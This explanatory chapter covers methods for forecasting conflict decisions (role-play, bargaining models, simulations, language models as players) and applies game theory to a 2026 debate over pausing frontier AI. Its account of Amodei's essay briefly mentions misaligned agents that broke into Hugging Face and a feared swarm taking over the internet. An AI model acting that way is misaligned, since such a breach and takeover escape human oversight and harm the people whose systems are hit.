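### Running one for a release decision

*Role Playing* (2001), by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong (not the Armstrong of the AI race model), gives practical instructions. Each party gets a private brief, and everyone gets the same description of the situation, about a page long. For a release decision, the private briefs might include these facts:

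| Role | Private information |
|---|---|
| Lab A | Its model failed one of its last safety tests |
| Lab B | It has announced a launch in two months, but its engineers expect to need four |
| Regulator | Its lawyers think it can recall a released model, but aren't sure |
| Outside evaluator | It knows about A's failed test but needs A's permission to publish |

For an oversight decision, the inspector's brief could include how many inspections the inspector can still carry out, and the developer's brief could include what the developer gains by breaking the rules.

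Players should read their role before the shared description, because a role changes how people interpret the facts. In a 1995 experiment on a legal dispute, pairs who learned their roles first reached different outcomes from pairs who learned them afterwards. Having two people play each party lets them discuss tactics in private. Players should improvise but stay in role. Armstrong found little evidence that players need to resemble the people they represent, so students can often stand in for executives. He suggests asking some groups to act as they would in that position and others to act as they think the real decision-maker would. If the two kinds of group decide differently, the forecast deserves less confidence.

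The umpire decides outcomes that no player controls, such as whether a released model misbehaves. It is best to set the probabilities beforehand and roll dice, because an umpire who improvises brings in their own diagnosis.

Before the session, each player writes down what they expect the others to do. Afterwards, each player separately writes down what the group decided and what surprised them. If two players report different decisions, they may have understood the same agreement differently, which is useful to know before signing a real one. The analyst can then add the surprising moves to the option table and repeat the stability tests.

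Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, five with one description of the situation and five with another, in case the wording affects the result. He also advises giving players a list of possible decisions when these are obvious, since this makes the outcomes easier to count. But players can overlook an option that isn't on the list, so the first few sessions should not use a list.

An analyst can also change a single fact between sessions. For example, a court might order lab B to stop in half of them. Lab A's reaction, like its real conduct, helps to tell a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma, but only for the situation in the brief, which may differ from the one the real lab faces.

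### Green's tests on real conflicts

Kesten Green gave people disguised descriptions of real conflicts and asked them which decision on a list had actually been made. Some people used only their own judgement. Game theorists received the same material by e-mail. Other groups, mostly of students, acted the conflict out until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within about an hour.

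The 2002 study used six conflicts and 933 role-players. Role-playing groups were correct in 64% of their forecasts, 21 game theorists in 37%, and people using unaided judgement in 28%. Random choice would have been correct 27% of the time. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, dropped one conflict in which the opposing side had been absent and added three new ones. The table gives the combined percentages of correct forecasts.

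| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telecoms takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers' dispute over new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
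| Iraq and Syria's dispute over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

Role-play was the most accurate method in all eight conflicts. If it were no better than game theorists' judgement, the chance of it doing better in all eight would be 1 in 256. The most common role-play outcome was correct in seven of the conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was correct in three. When Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts to predict each method's accuracy, their median prediction was higher for game theorists (50%) than for role-play (40%) or unaided judgement (30%).

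The benefit of role-play seems to come from the interaction between players rather than from thinking about the other side. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, asked people to imagine themselves in each party's position without acting anything out. Across nine conflicts, students of organisational behaviour were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduate students 31%, against a chance level of 28%. Groups who acted out the roles were right 60% of the time. An executive who only imagines a rival's point of view is therefore unlikely to gain much from it.

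Analysts who can't assemble groups can instead use *structured analogies*, a systematic comparison with similar past conflicts. Green (2003), in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found that experts who used this method were right 45% of the time.

### Objections to the tests

The economist Ido Erev and colleagues, and separately Paul Goodwin, suggested that game theorists might do better on other types of conflict. To address this objection, Green looked up which types game theorists had tried to forecast in their own research and chose his three new conflicts accordingly. Game theorists forecast 39% correctly on the new three, up from 26% on the earlier five, but role-players got 63% on the new three. Green also compared the four conflicts that game theorists found easiest with the four they found hardest. In both groups, role-play had an error rate nearly half lower than the game theorists'.

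Green may not have tested game theory itself. He defined it as what game theorists do when they face a practical forecasting problem, and he accepts that there is no evidence they built formal models. Many of the game theorists spent less than 40 minutes on a forecast. Those who spent longer were no more accurate, but the study can't show how well a carefully built model would have done.

Gary Bolton objected that designing a role-play already requires some knowledge of game theory, according to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog post summarising a commentary by George Wright. Someone has to decide who gets a role, what each brief contains and which decisions are possible. Green did this work for all the participants, including the game theorists, and wrote most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts had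 ended. An analyst advising on a release today doesn't have this help, so the tests don't show that role-play can replace the earlier steps of a diagnosis.

Green (2002) replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* that none of his critics' concerns threatened his conclusion, and he invited advocates of game theory to repeat the research. Three years later, the only comparisons of this kind he could find were still his own and Armstrong's. Eight conflicts are also a small sample, and none was about AI.

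Most of the eight had two main parties, which suits role-play. Armstrong describes a university that had staged mock conventions since 1908 to predict whom an American party would nominate for president. The conventions had so many delegates and interests to represent that they did no better than opinion polls. Role-play should therefore work better for a dispute between one developer and its regulator than for a race among several companies and states.

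### Bargaining forecasts by computer

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (not the co-author of the AGI race model described earlier) has forecast political decisions by computer since the 1980s. As he explains in Cato Unbound's *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (2011), he asks experts who wants to influence the decision, what outcome each of these players advocates, how focused they are on the issue, how flexible they are and how much clout they have. A model, rather than the experts, then forecasts the outcome by simulating how the players will deal with one another.

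A much simpler calculation, which some rival models use, is an average of the players' positions, weighted by clout and focus. Suppose three parties are negotiating how long a lab should delay a release:

| Party | Preferred delay | Clout | Focus | Weight (clout × focus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 0 months | 80 | 90% | 72 |
| Regulator | 12 months | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Rival lab | 6 months | 40 | 80% | 32 |

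The forecast is (0 × 72 + 12 × 30 + 6 × 32)/134, or about 4.1 months. If the regulator gives the issue its full attention, its weight doubles and the forecast rises to 5.6 months. So a wrong guess about how busy the regulator is could change the forecast by six weeks.

Bueno de Mesquita says the CIA and others credit methods like his with about 90% accuracy. A Hoover Institution article quotes Stanley Feder, a former senior CIA analyst, as saying the agency tested the model on scores of issues before the outcomes were known and found it accurate 90% of the time.

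This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. If nothing changed in 85% of such disputes, someone who always predicted no change would be right 85% of the time. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert forecasts, called for open competition between methods in peer-reviewed publications. *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) accepts that standard and replies that Bueno de Mesquita and others have published hundreds of forecasts, most of them before the outcome was known.

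His model did better than rival models on European Union decisions in 1994, but rival models did better in a larger test in 2006. He reports that his newer model beats them on the 2006 data, but those outcomes were already known, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast.

Bueno de Mesquita's most famous success, a 1984 forecast that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would lead Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini, is also open to doubt. *Criticism of Bueno de Mesquita's Theories* (2011), a hostile website, points out that the New York Times had already named both men as likely successors in 1982. It adds that the experts who supplied the model's data rated Rafsanjani the most influential individual in the country, though press accounts describe him as obscure at the time. The model may have added little to what the experts already knew. The site also records that in February 2011 Bueno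 de Mesquita thought the Arab uprisings were unlikely to spread to Libya, but an uprising soon began there. However, he says he warned investors in May 2010 that Egypt's government might fall within a year, and it did.

For an AI decision, the list of questions is probably more useful than the forecast. Focus and clout are easy to leave out of a payoff table. For example, a regulator may care a lot about AI but still be too busy to act.

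### Tabletop exercises about AI

In *Intelligence Rising*, the best-documented game about AI races, teams act as governments and technology companies over several simulated years. Its facilitators reported in 2024 on 43 games played over four years. Racing often destabilised the games. Players repeatedly made international agreements and then had trouble keeping them, and sudden crises changed the course of play. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal. A pause-or-race table omits the theft of a rival's model, so an analyst who uses one should consider adding it as an option.

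These findings are facilitators' impressions, and facilitators also help decide what happens in a game. The findings are good evidence that players think of certain moves, but weaker evidence of how often real governments would make them.

Later exercises have explored narrower situations. The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises for *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence. In a RAND exercise from the same year, players acting as senior American officials faced cyberattacks of unclear origin. Their preferred response depended heavily on whether they thought the attacks came from people or an AI system, so they had to identify the attacker before they could choose a strategy.

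Results like these give only rough probabilities when there are few sessions. Armstrong reads a strike in four out of five role-play sessions as an 80% chance of a strike, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%. With strikes in eight out of ten sessions, the interval would be 44% to 97%. Something that never happens in ten sessions could still have a one-in-four chance of happening in the next.

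More sessions reduce this kind of error but not errors in the scenario. If the designers assume that AI progress will be very fast, even a thousand sessions will only show how people behave under that assumption. Players also risk nothing by starting a simulated war, and people who attend the same exercise often share the same ideas about AI.

### Estimating a game from simulations

If a computer can simulate the situation, an analyst can run it thousands of times and build a payoff table from the results. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, developed this approach, called *empirical game-theoretic analysis*, in the 2000s to study automated trading. Whereas structural estimation infers payoffs from what real players did, this method measures them inside a simulator:

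1. Choose a few strategies for each player.
2. Simulate every combination many times and average the payoffs.
3. Find the equilibria of the resulting table.
4. Search for a new strategy that does better against an equilibrium. If there is one, add it and go back to step 2.

Suppose a simulation of two labs over two years starts with two strategies, always pausing and always racing. The average payoffs are T = 50, R = 30, P = 10 and S = 0, which make the game a prisoner's dilemma. The analyst then adds *matching*, which means pausing at first and then copying the rival's last visible move. The table shows what the row player earns with each strategy.

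| | Rival pauses | Rival races | Rival matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Race** | 50 | 10 | 13 |
| **Match** | 30 | 8 | 30 |

Both labs matching is now an equilibrium, because a lab that switches to racing sees its payoff drop from 30 to 13. Both labs racing is still an equilibrium. If each lab expects the other either to race or to match, the choice is a stag hunt, and matching is better when the chance that the rival will match is above about 11%. The analyst changed the diagnosis by adding a strategy, although the simulated world stayed the same.

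If a further search finds that a lab can earn 45 against a matching rival by pausing in public and training in secret, both labs matching would no longer be an equilibrium. The analyst can stop when the search finds no better strategy, but real labs may still think of one that the search missed or the simulator doesn't allow.

The averages also have to be precise enough to distinguish between strategies. Against a racing rival, racing earns only 2 more than matching. If results typically vary by 20 from one run to the next, each average from 100 runs has a standard error of 2, so the difference could easily be chance. With 10,000 runs, the standard error falls to 0.2. The number of runs needed also grows quickly with the number of players. Five interchangeable players with ten strategies each can produce 2,002 different combinations, each of which needs its own runs.

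### Language models as players

Language models can play hundreds of sessions in the time people need for one. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had copies of GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini play 320 games. In each period, players could attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The instructions ranked the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, with attacking in place of racing.

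| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players who know the game lasts ten periods | 100% |
| Two players who can send public messages | 42.5% |

These results fit familiar theories but don't always support the theories' reasoning. In the two-player version, nearly all the attacks came in the first period. If each player attacks independently with the same probability, a 65% chance of conflict between two players becomes 79% with three. This calculation overstates the effect because the models differ in how readily they attack, but adding a player still adds a source of attacks, even if nobody becomes more fearful. By strict backward reasoning, players who knew that the game had ten periods should have attacked at once, but they kept the peace for 1.7 periods on average.

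Chupilkin uses the models to explore theories and suggest hypotheses, and doesn't claim that the results carry over to states. The games can help someone decide what to test in a role-play, such as what happens with and without a channel for messages, but a government can't use them to estimate how likely its rival is to attack.

Asking a model to play a particular actor is risky. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) assigned four copies of a model the roles of an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs favoured pollution. In one of these, a trade embargo made clean production impossible and polluting production seven times as profitable as usual.

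When the players had *personas*, short descriptions of their identity and motives, they almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when given the full payoff table. With the table but no personas, Qwen2.5-7B reached it in 65% of runs and Qwen2.5-32B in 90%, while Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B never did. An analyst who ran the game only with personas might have concluded that the industrialist wanted to protect the environment, when the result came from how the models played their roles.

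But removing the personas doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the payoffs. In the 41 scenarios where the payoffs favoured cooperation, Qwen2.5-32B reached an equilibrium in 96.1% of runs when it had neither personas nor a payoff table. Adding the table reduced this to 16.6%. The wording of the personas also mattered, since seven versions of the same roles produced more than two different outcomes per scenario on average. All four models are small and old by current standards, so newer ones may handle payoffs better, but an analyst would have to test that.

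Comparing models with people is more informative. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and more than a hundred national security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on individual actions, and some were more aggressive. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Personas therefore had too little influence in this experiment, though they had too much in the previous one. Before using a model to play a rival, an analyst should check whether its choices respond to changes in the payoffs but not to changes in wording alone.

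### Turning a description into a game

Language models can also do the routine part of a diagnosis by turning a description of a conflict into a formal game that a program can solve. Agnieszka Mensfelt, Kostas Stathis and Vince Trencsenyi tested this in 2024 with GPT-4o. The program could run 98% of the games GPT-4o wrote, but only 88% represented the situation correctly.

The gap between these figures matters because a wrong game that runs still produces an equilibrium, and the output doesn't show that the game is wrong. At 88% accuracy, the chance of translating ten independent descriptions without a mistake is about 28%. Newer models should make fewer errors, but a real policy document seldom states how its author ranks the outcomes, so a model's ranking is often a guess. An analyst can have several models formalise the same text separately and compare the players, options and rankings.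 If these differ, the text is probably ambiguous. Even if they match, someone who knows the case should still check each ranking against the source, because the models may all have matched the text to the same familiar story and filled in its usual payoffs.

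## Testing the diagnosis on the 2026 dispute over pausing

In the autumn of 2026, people who agreed that AI was becoming dangerous argued about whether a leading company should stop building it, even if it had to stop alone. They published much of their reasoning, so an analyst can sort their assumptions into the parts of a game and see which assumptions lead to which advice.

### From pacing to stopping

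On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown how a misaligned group might behave. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and he argued that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. *Pacing* meant taking enough time to make each model safe, without halting training. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did. Limits on speed would need an agreement among companies in democratic countries and, if possible, one with authoritarian governments too.

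*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that failing to do so would show they only wanted to shape regulation in their own favour or influence an election.

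On 30 November, Amodei proposed principles for a law and described steps that Anthropic was already taking (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Lotz highlights two of these steps (*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

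By then the writer Scott Alexander had published *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", is his name for the view that safety-minded companies should stop, their staff should resign and safety-minded countries should restrict AI, whether or not anyone else does the same. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander thinks a global pause, which he calls Plan A, is the best outcome but probably won't happen. Plan C is everything else, and he thinks many of the futures that go well depend on it. In his view, SURA would wreck Plan C and make even Plan A less likely.

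In the Plan C that Buterin (2026) describes in *Contra Scott on SURA*, safety-minded companies race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and work on making one AI as safe as possible, then release it just before the careless companies catch up. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that people on every side of a conflict believe they are the good ones. He wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and he thinks Plan C fails this test.

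The blogger Nicholas Decker sides with Alexander. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that careful companies need a lead so they can accept delays and monitoring, and that a pause now would give up that lead. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. He also thinks nobody will ever know for certain that alignment has succeeded, so a pause that required certainty would never end.

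Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, one leading company stops its capability research on terms that suit its own teams, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if nobody follows. Mowshowitz also defends stopping, but thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look. He expects that reasonable calls to stop would help even Plan C, though he isn't sure.

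### Six positions in one table

Here "careful" and "careless" describe how seriously a company takes the risk of losing control of AI.

| Position | Players | Options | Payoffs | Information | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | US companies, the US government, China | Slow down together; take some steps alone | Slowing together is best; falling behind China is very bad | Evaluators inside companies can check promises | Each new model is another round, while the lead over China lasts |
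| Alexander | Careful companies, careless companies, governments | Pause globally; race now and pause late; stop alone | A global pause is best, then a pause among careful companies; stopping alone is worse than racing | Careful companies will recognise the critical moment | One late round matters most |
| Irving | A leading company and others that may follow | Pause, then continue or resume | A joint pause is best; a failed pause is affordable | It may be unclear whether others have followed | A company can resume after a failed pause |
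| Mowshowitz | Companies, their staff, governments, the public | Stop, resign and speak out while also seeking a global pause | A global pause is best; racing has a high price | Nobody knows how hard alignment is | Each advance uses up time |
| Buterin | Everyone, including companies in other countries | Only what one would accept from a rival | No side's victory counts for more because it thinks it is good | Nobody can be sure of being the good side | The same rule applies to every conflict |
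| Decker | Careful leaders, careless followers | Pause now, or save the lead for later delays | Pausing now wastes the lead | Nobody will know when alignment is solved | There will be many later chances to delay |

Some of these cells are inferences. For example, the table lists Alexander as believing that careful companies can tell when AI is about to become dangerous, because Plan C works only if they can.

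### Sorting the disagreements

Much of the disagreement between Alexander and Irving comes from considering different options. In Alexander's definition, the company stops "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway", while Irving's company has a plan. Alexander could accept that his argument doesn't cover a pause that ends, and Irving could accept that stopping for good without a plan is a mistake, without either of them changing his values or forecasts.

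The dispute is also partly about who is making the decision. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander compares stopping alone to Ukraine surrendering, or to a country giving up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. In each case the decision-maker is on one side of a contest that will continue whatever it decides. Pace suggests imagining instead that the government of Mexico learns that drug cartels are planning a coup, and that a second militia plans to seize power first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. The government can arrest both groups. Alexander's comparisons suit a company that cannot stop its rivals, and Pace's suits a government that can stop every company, so both could be right. The Mexican case helps less with Pace's other question, whether an employee of such a company should stay, because an employee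 can't arrest anyone.

The companies may also be misnaming their game. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview with its fellow Connor Martin, describes them as seeing "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. If they would slow down once they had that assurance, they are in a stag hunt instead.

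Other disagreements are about facts. Amodei's 6 to 12 months refers to a takeover of the internet that might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, while Decker's three years refers to human extinction, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. They disagree more clearly about what a pause is for. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal about alignment from current models, while Decker doubts that research could ever show that a pause should end.

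People also disagree about whether development would restart after a pause. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that investors would lose confidence during a pause, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Someone who ranks the outcomes this way may prefer mutual racing to mutual pausing, as in a deadlock game. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) sees little risk that people would abandon such a valuable technology for an extremely long time. She considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little.

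Moral disagreements are harder to spot because people often express them as forecasts. An analyst can ask two questions:

1. Would you still want the company to stop if you were certain that nobody would follow?
2. Would you still want it to stop if someone else would then build the same system, at the same time and with the same risk?

Irving's company resumes training if nobody follows, so his case depends largely on how rivals respond. Someone who answers yes to the first question and no to the second thinks the company's own racing adds danger, which is a claim about payoffs that evidence could change. Someone who answers yes to both probably thinks it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, whatever the consequences of refusing, so estimates of a rival's behaviour won't settle the matter for them.

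### Three options and an uncertain rival

Suppose a leading developer can race, pause with no end date, or pause for a limited time. Its main rival sees the choice and responds. The chance that the rival also pauses if the developer does is *w*. This differs from *q*, the chance that a rival pauses when it can't see what the other side has done. If the developer races, the rival races too, and the developer gets a payoff of 2.

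| Option | If the rival follows | If it does not | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | Does not apply | 2 | 2 |
| **Open-ended pause** | 4 | 0 | 4*w* |
| **Limited pause** | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 + 2.5*w* |

The open-ended pause beats racing if *w* is above 50%, and the limited pause beats racing if *w* is above 20%. If a limited pause fails, the developer loses only 0.5 because it goes back to racing with a smaller lead.

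The limited pause is also better than the open-ended one at every *w* below 100%. Someone who prefers the open-ended pause must therefore claim that rivals are more likely to follow it, perhaps because a company that gives up the race for good would alarm the public more than one that takes a break. If rivals have a 30% chance of following a limited pause, it is worth 2.25, and an open-ended pause is better only if rivals have more than a 56% chance of following it. Alexander's claim that SURA makes a global pause less likely implies the opposite effect. Measuring the effect would do more to settle this part of the dispute than another analogy would.

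The 30% can be an average over two models of the rival. In one, the rival has stag hunt payoffs but may not trust the developer, so it follows with 60% probability. In the other, the rival always races. An analyst who considers the models equally likely gets 30%.

| Option | Rival that may follow | Rival that always races | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Open-ended pause** | 2.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
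| **Limited pause** | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

When the two models are kept separate instead of averaged, the limited pause is the best option against the first rival and falls 0.5 short of the best against the second. In their worse cases, racing falls short by 1 and the open-ended pause by 2. Someone who distrusts the equal odds can still prefer the limited pause because its largest shortfall is the smallest of the three. It also has the highest average as long as the first model is more than one-third likely.

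Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes that the United States stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Because the rival in this case is China, *w* may be quite different from the chance that one American company follows another.

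### What reverses the choice

*Sensitivity analysis* means changing the assumptions to see which changes alter the decision. The table starts from *w* = 30%, where the limited pause is worth 2.25, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Racing becomes better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival follows | 30% | Below 20% |
| Value of racing | 2 | Above 2.25 |
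| Value of a limited pause that nobody follows | 1.5 | Below 1.14 |
| Value of a joint pause | 4 | Below 3.17 |
| Chance that a third developer spoils a joint pause | 0% | Above 33% |
| Chance of misjudging whether the rival has followed | 0% | Above 14% |

Racing becomes the better choice once the lead a developer loses in a failed pause is worth more than 0.86. If the loss is 0.5 for a six-week pause and grows steadily with time, pausing remains the better choice for up to about ten weeks. But the loss may not grow steadily. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a developer could fall from first place to third in the last two of those weeks.

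**The value of racing.** Plan C assumes that a careful company will use its lead for safety work at the critical moment. If this raises the value of racing by just over 0.25, racing is better than a limited pause. Whether it does depends on how much lead the company will have and whether it will really stop. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects that Anthropic would have less than a month of lead. So short a lead weakens Plan C, and it also means that the company would give up less by pausing now, because the lead would not have allowed much safety research.

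Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, warns that a driver who waits to brake until the car is near a cliff is taking a risk, even if they know where the edge is, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. Westover is criticising a different proposal, which would halt a company when auditors reject its safety case, but the warning also applies to Plan C.

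The value of racing can also be lower than 2. If the probability of doom is high enough to bring it below 1.5, the limited pause is better than racing, even against a rival that never follows.

Suppose a third developer never pauses and has a probability *c* of catching up and spoiling a joint pause. If that happens, the developer that paused resumes and gets 1.5. The limited pause is now worth 1.5 + 2.5*w*(1 − *c*), so it beats racing only if *w*(1 − *c*) is above 20%. This requires *c* to be below one-third when *w* = 30%, and below two-thirds when *w* = 60%.

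Meta could be the third developer, given Zuckerberg's objections, and so could Chinese companies. Berkowitz reported in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei concluded that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. *c* therefore depends on how long the pause lasts. It may be small for a six-week pause and close to 100% for a ten-year pause without an agreement that includes China. The third developer can also reduce *w*, because the rival faces the same threat and may be less willing to follow.

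Irving points out that persuading companies to pause if others do may be no easier than persuading them to pause unconditionally. A conditional promise obliges a company to act on unclear evidence about what others are doing and why, which companies seldom do. His own proposal has the same difficulty, because someone has to decide whether enough rivals have followed.

There are two ways to get this wrong. The developer may wrongly conclude that the rival has not followed, and resume. The joint pause then collapses, and the developer gets 1.5 instead of 4. Or it may wrongly conclude that the rival has followed, and go on pausing alone. It then gets 0 instead of 1.5. If each mistake has probability *e*, the limited pause is worth

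1.5 + 2.5*w*(1 − *e*) − 1.5*e*(1 − *w*).

With *w* at 30%, an error rate of 10% leaves this at 2.07, just above the value for racing, and one of 20% lowers it to 1.89. An error rate of 20% seems quite possible when the rival can keep a training run secret. Placing outside evaluators in both companies would help, as long as they can report while the pause is still in force.

If wolajacy is right that a pause would probably end investment in AI, a joint pause might be worth less than 3.17, and less than 2 to someone who badly wants superintelligence. If Grace is right, it keeps most of its value.

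Changing one assumption at a time can make a decision look safer than it is. Suppose a failed pause is worth 1.3, the third developer has a 15% chance of spoiling a joint pause and the error rate is 5%. No single one of these changes reverses the choice, but together they lower the value of the limited pause to 1.91, so the developer should race. None of the changes in the table makes the open-ended pause the best option. That would take evidence that rivals are much more likely to follow it, or a moral reason that doesn't depend on what they do.

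### What is worth finding out

The *value of information* is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before choosing. A developer that knew which of the two models of its rival was correct would pause against the first rival and get 3, and race against the second and get 2. It would average 2.5, compared with 2.25 without the information, so knowing the rival's type is worth at most 0.25.

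Real evidence is worth less. Suppose the developer first proposes mutual inspections and, as in an earlier example, a rival that may follow accepts with a probability of 70%, while one that always races accepts with a probability of 20%. The overall chance of acceptance is 45%. If the rival accepts, *w* rises to 47% and the limited pause is worth 2.67. If it refuses, *w* falls to 16% and the developer races for 2. The average is 0.45 × 2.67 + 0.55 × 2 = 2.3, so the proposal is worth 0.05. The developer should skip it if the resulting delay would lose more than 0.05.

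Information that can't change the choice has no value for this decision. If the developer already knows that *w* is at least 40% and accepts the other starting values, a survey that narrowed the range further wouldn't change its choice of a limited pause.

The events of the autumn already provide some evidence about *w*. ABC News reported that by 16 September OpenAI had also committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI seems to have followed a rival's unilateral step within days, but it had declared support for common testing and cooperation before Amodei's essay appeared, so it may have been moving that way already. Hosting evaluators also burdens a company much less than pausing does, so a high *w* for hosting evaluators doesn't imply a high *w* for pausing.

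Amodei thinks rivals often copy Anthropic's safety practices. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. This could plausibly raise *w*. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice to show that they fit in, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters. A practice that attracts staff also gives the company a benefit that makes up for the burden of adopting it, which a pause may not do.

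Anthropic's two voluntary steps are a weak test of whether rivals would follow a pause, because the steps are small. Lifland estimates from modelling that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since the company's other research continues. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. Both views can be correct, because a delay can reduce a company's lead without making the world much safer. If OpenAI and Google don't match these steps, it may be because they consider them too small to matter.

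Sacks's dare also tests whether a company is sincere, and passing is much stronger evidence than failing. Suppose a company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown has a 30% chance of slowing down alone, and an insincere one has a 5% chance. If an observer starts at even odds, a company that slows down alone is 86% likely to be sincere. A company that doesn't is still 42% likely to be sincere, because a sincere stag hunt player has good reason not to go first. The 86% figure assumes that slowing down is expensive enough to deter most insincere companies. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November announcement, so investors, at least, did not penalize the company for it.

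Several observations would tell an analyst more:

- whether a rival delays a training run after a leading company has delayed one, when it had no earlier plan to do so
- whether Meta speeds up when its competitors slow down
- whether evaluators working inside two companies agree about which training runs have stopped
- whether a company with a clear lead spends it on safety research, or releases its next model on schedule.

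### A procedure for other decisions

The same steps work for a release, an inspection or a treaty.

1. **Keep at least two models of the rival, each with a probability.** They should recommend different actions. Two models that both recommend racing provide no check on each other.
2. **Find the assumption on which the choice turns.** Compare how far each assumption would have to move with how uncertain it is. An error rate that reverses the choice at 14% deserves more attention than a payoff that would have to halve.
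3. **Ask what observation would settle that assumption**, and whether it would arrive in time and be worth its cost.
4. **Prefer an action that does well in every plausible model.** If the models disagree badly, look for a smaller or reversible version of the risky action, as Irving does.
5. **Write down what would change the diagnosis**, with dates, before acting, so that nobody can move the standard later.

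The developer in the example could keep its written record short. It might assign equal odds to the two kinds of rival and commit to pausing its largest training run for six weeks. The pause would continue if evaluators confirmed by the fifth week that the rival had stopped a comparable run, and would end if they found that the rival had started a new one. If the evaluators couldn't tell, the developer would extend the pause once, by two weeks, and then resume. It would also commit to reopening the decision if a third developer released a model within three months of the frontier.

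### When the decision comes before the diagnosis

Payoffs are easy to adjust, and nobody can check most of them. A company that has already decided to race can describe a prisoner's dilemma in which it has no choice but to race, or a world of careful and careless companies in which its lead protects everyone. Buterin thinks that a nationalist who wants America to win and a thoughtful supporter of Plan C both conclude that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good side, and that they should therefore build it faster.

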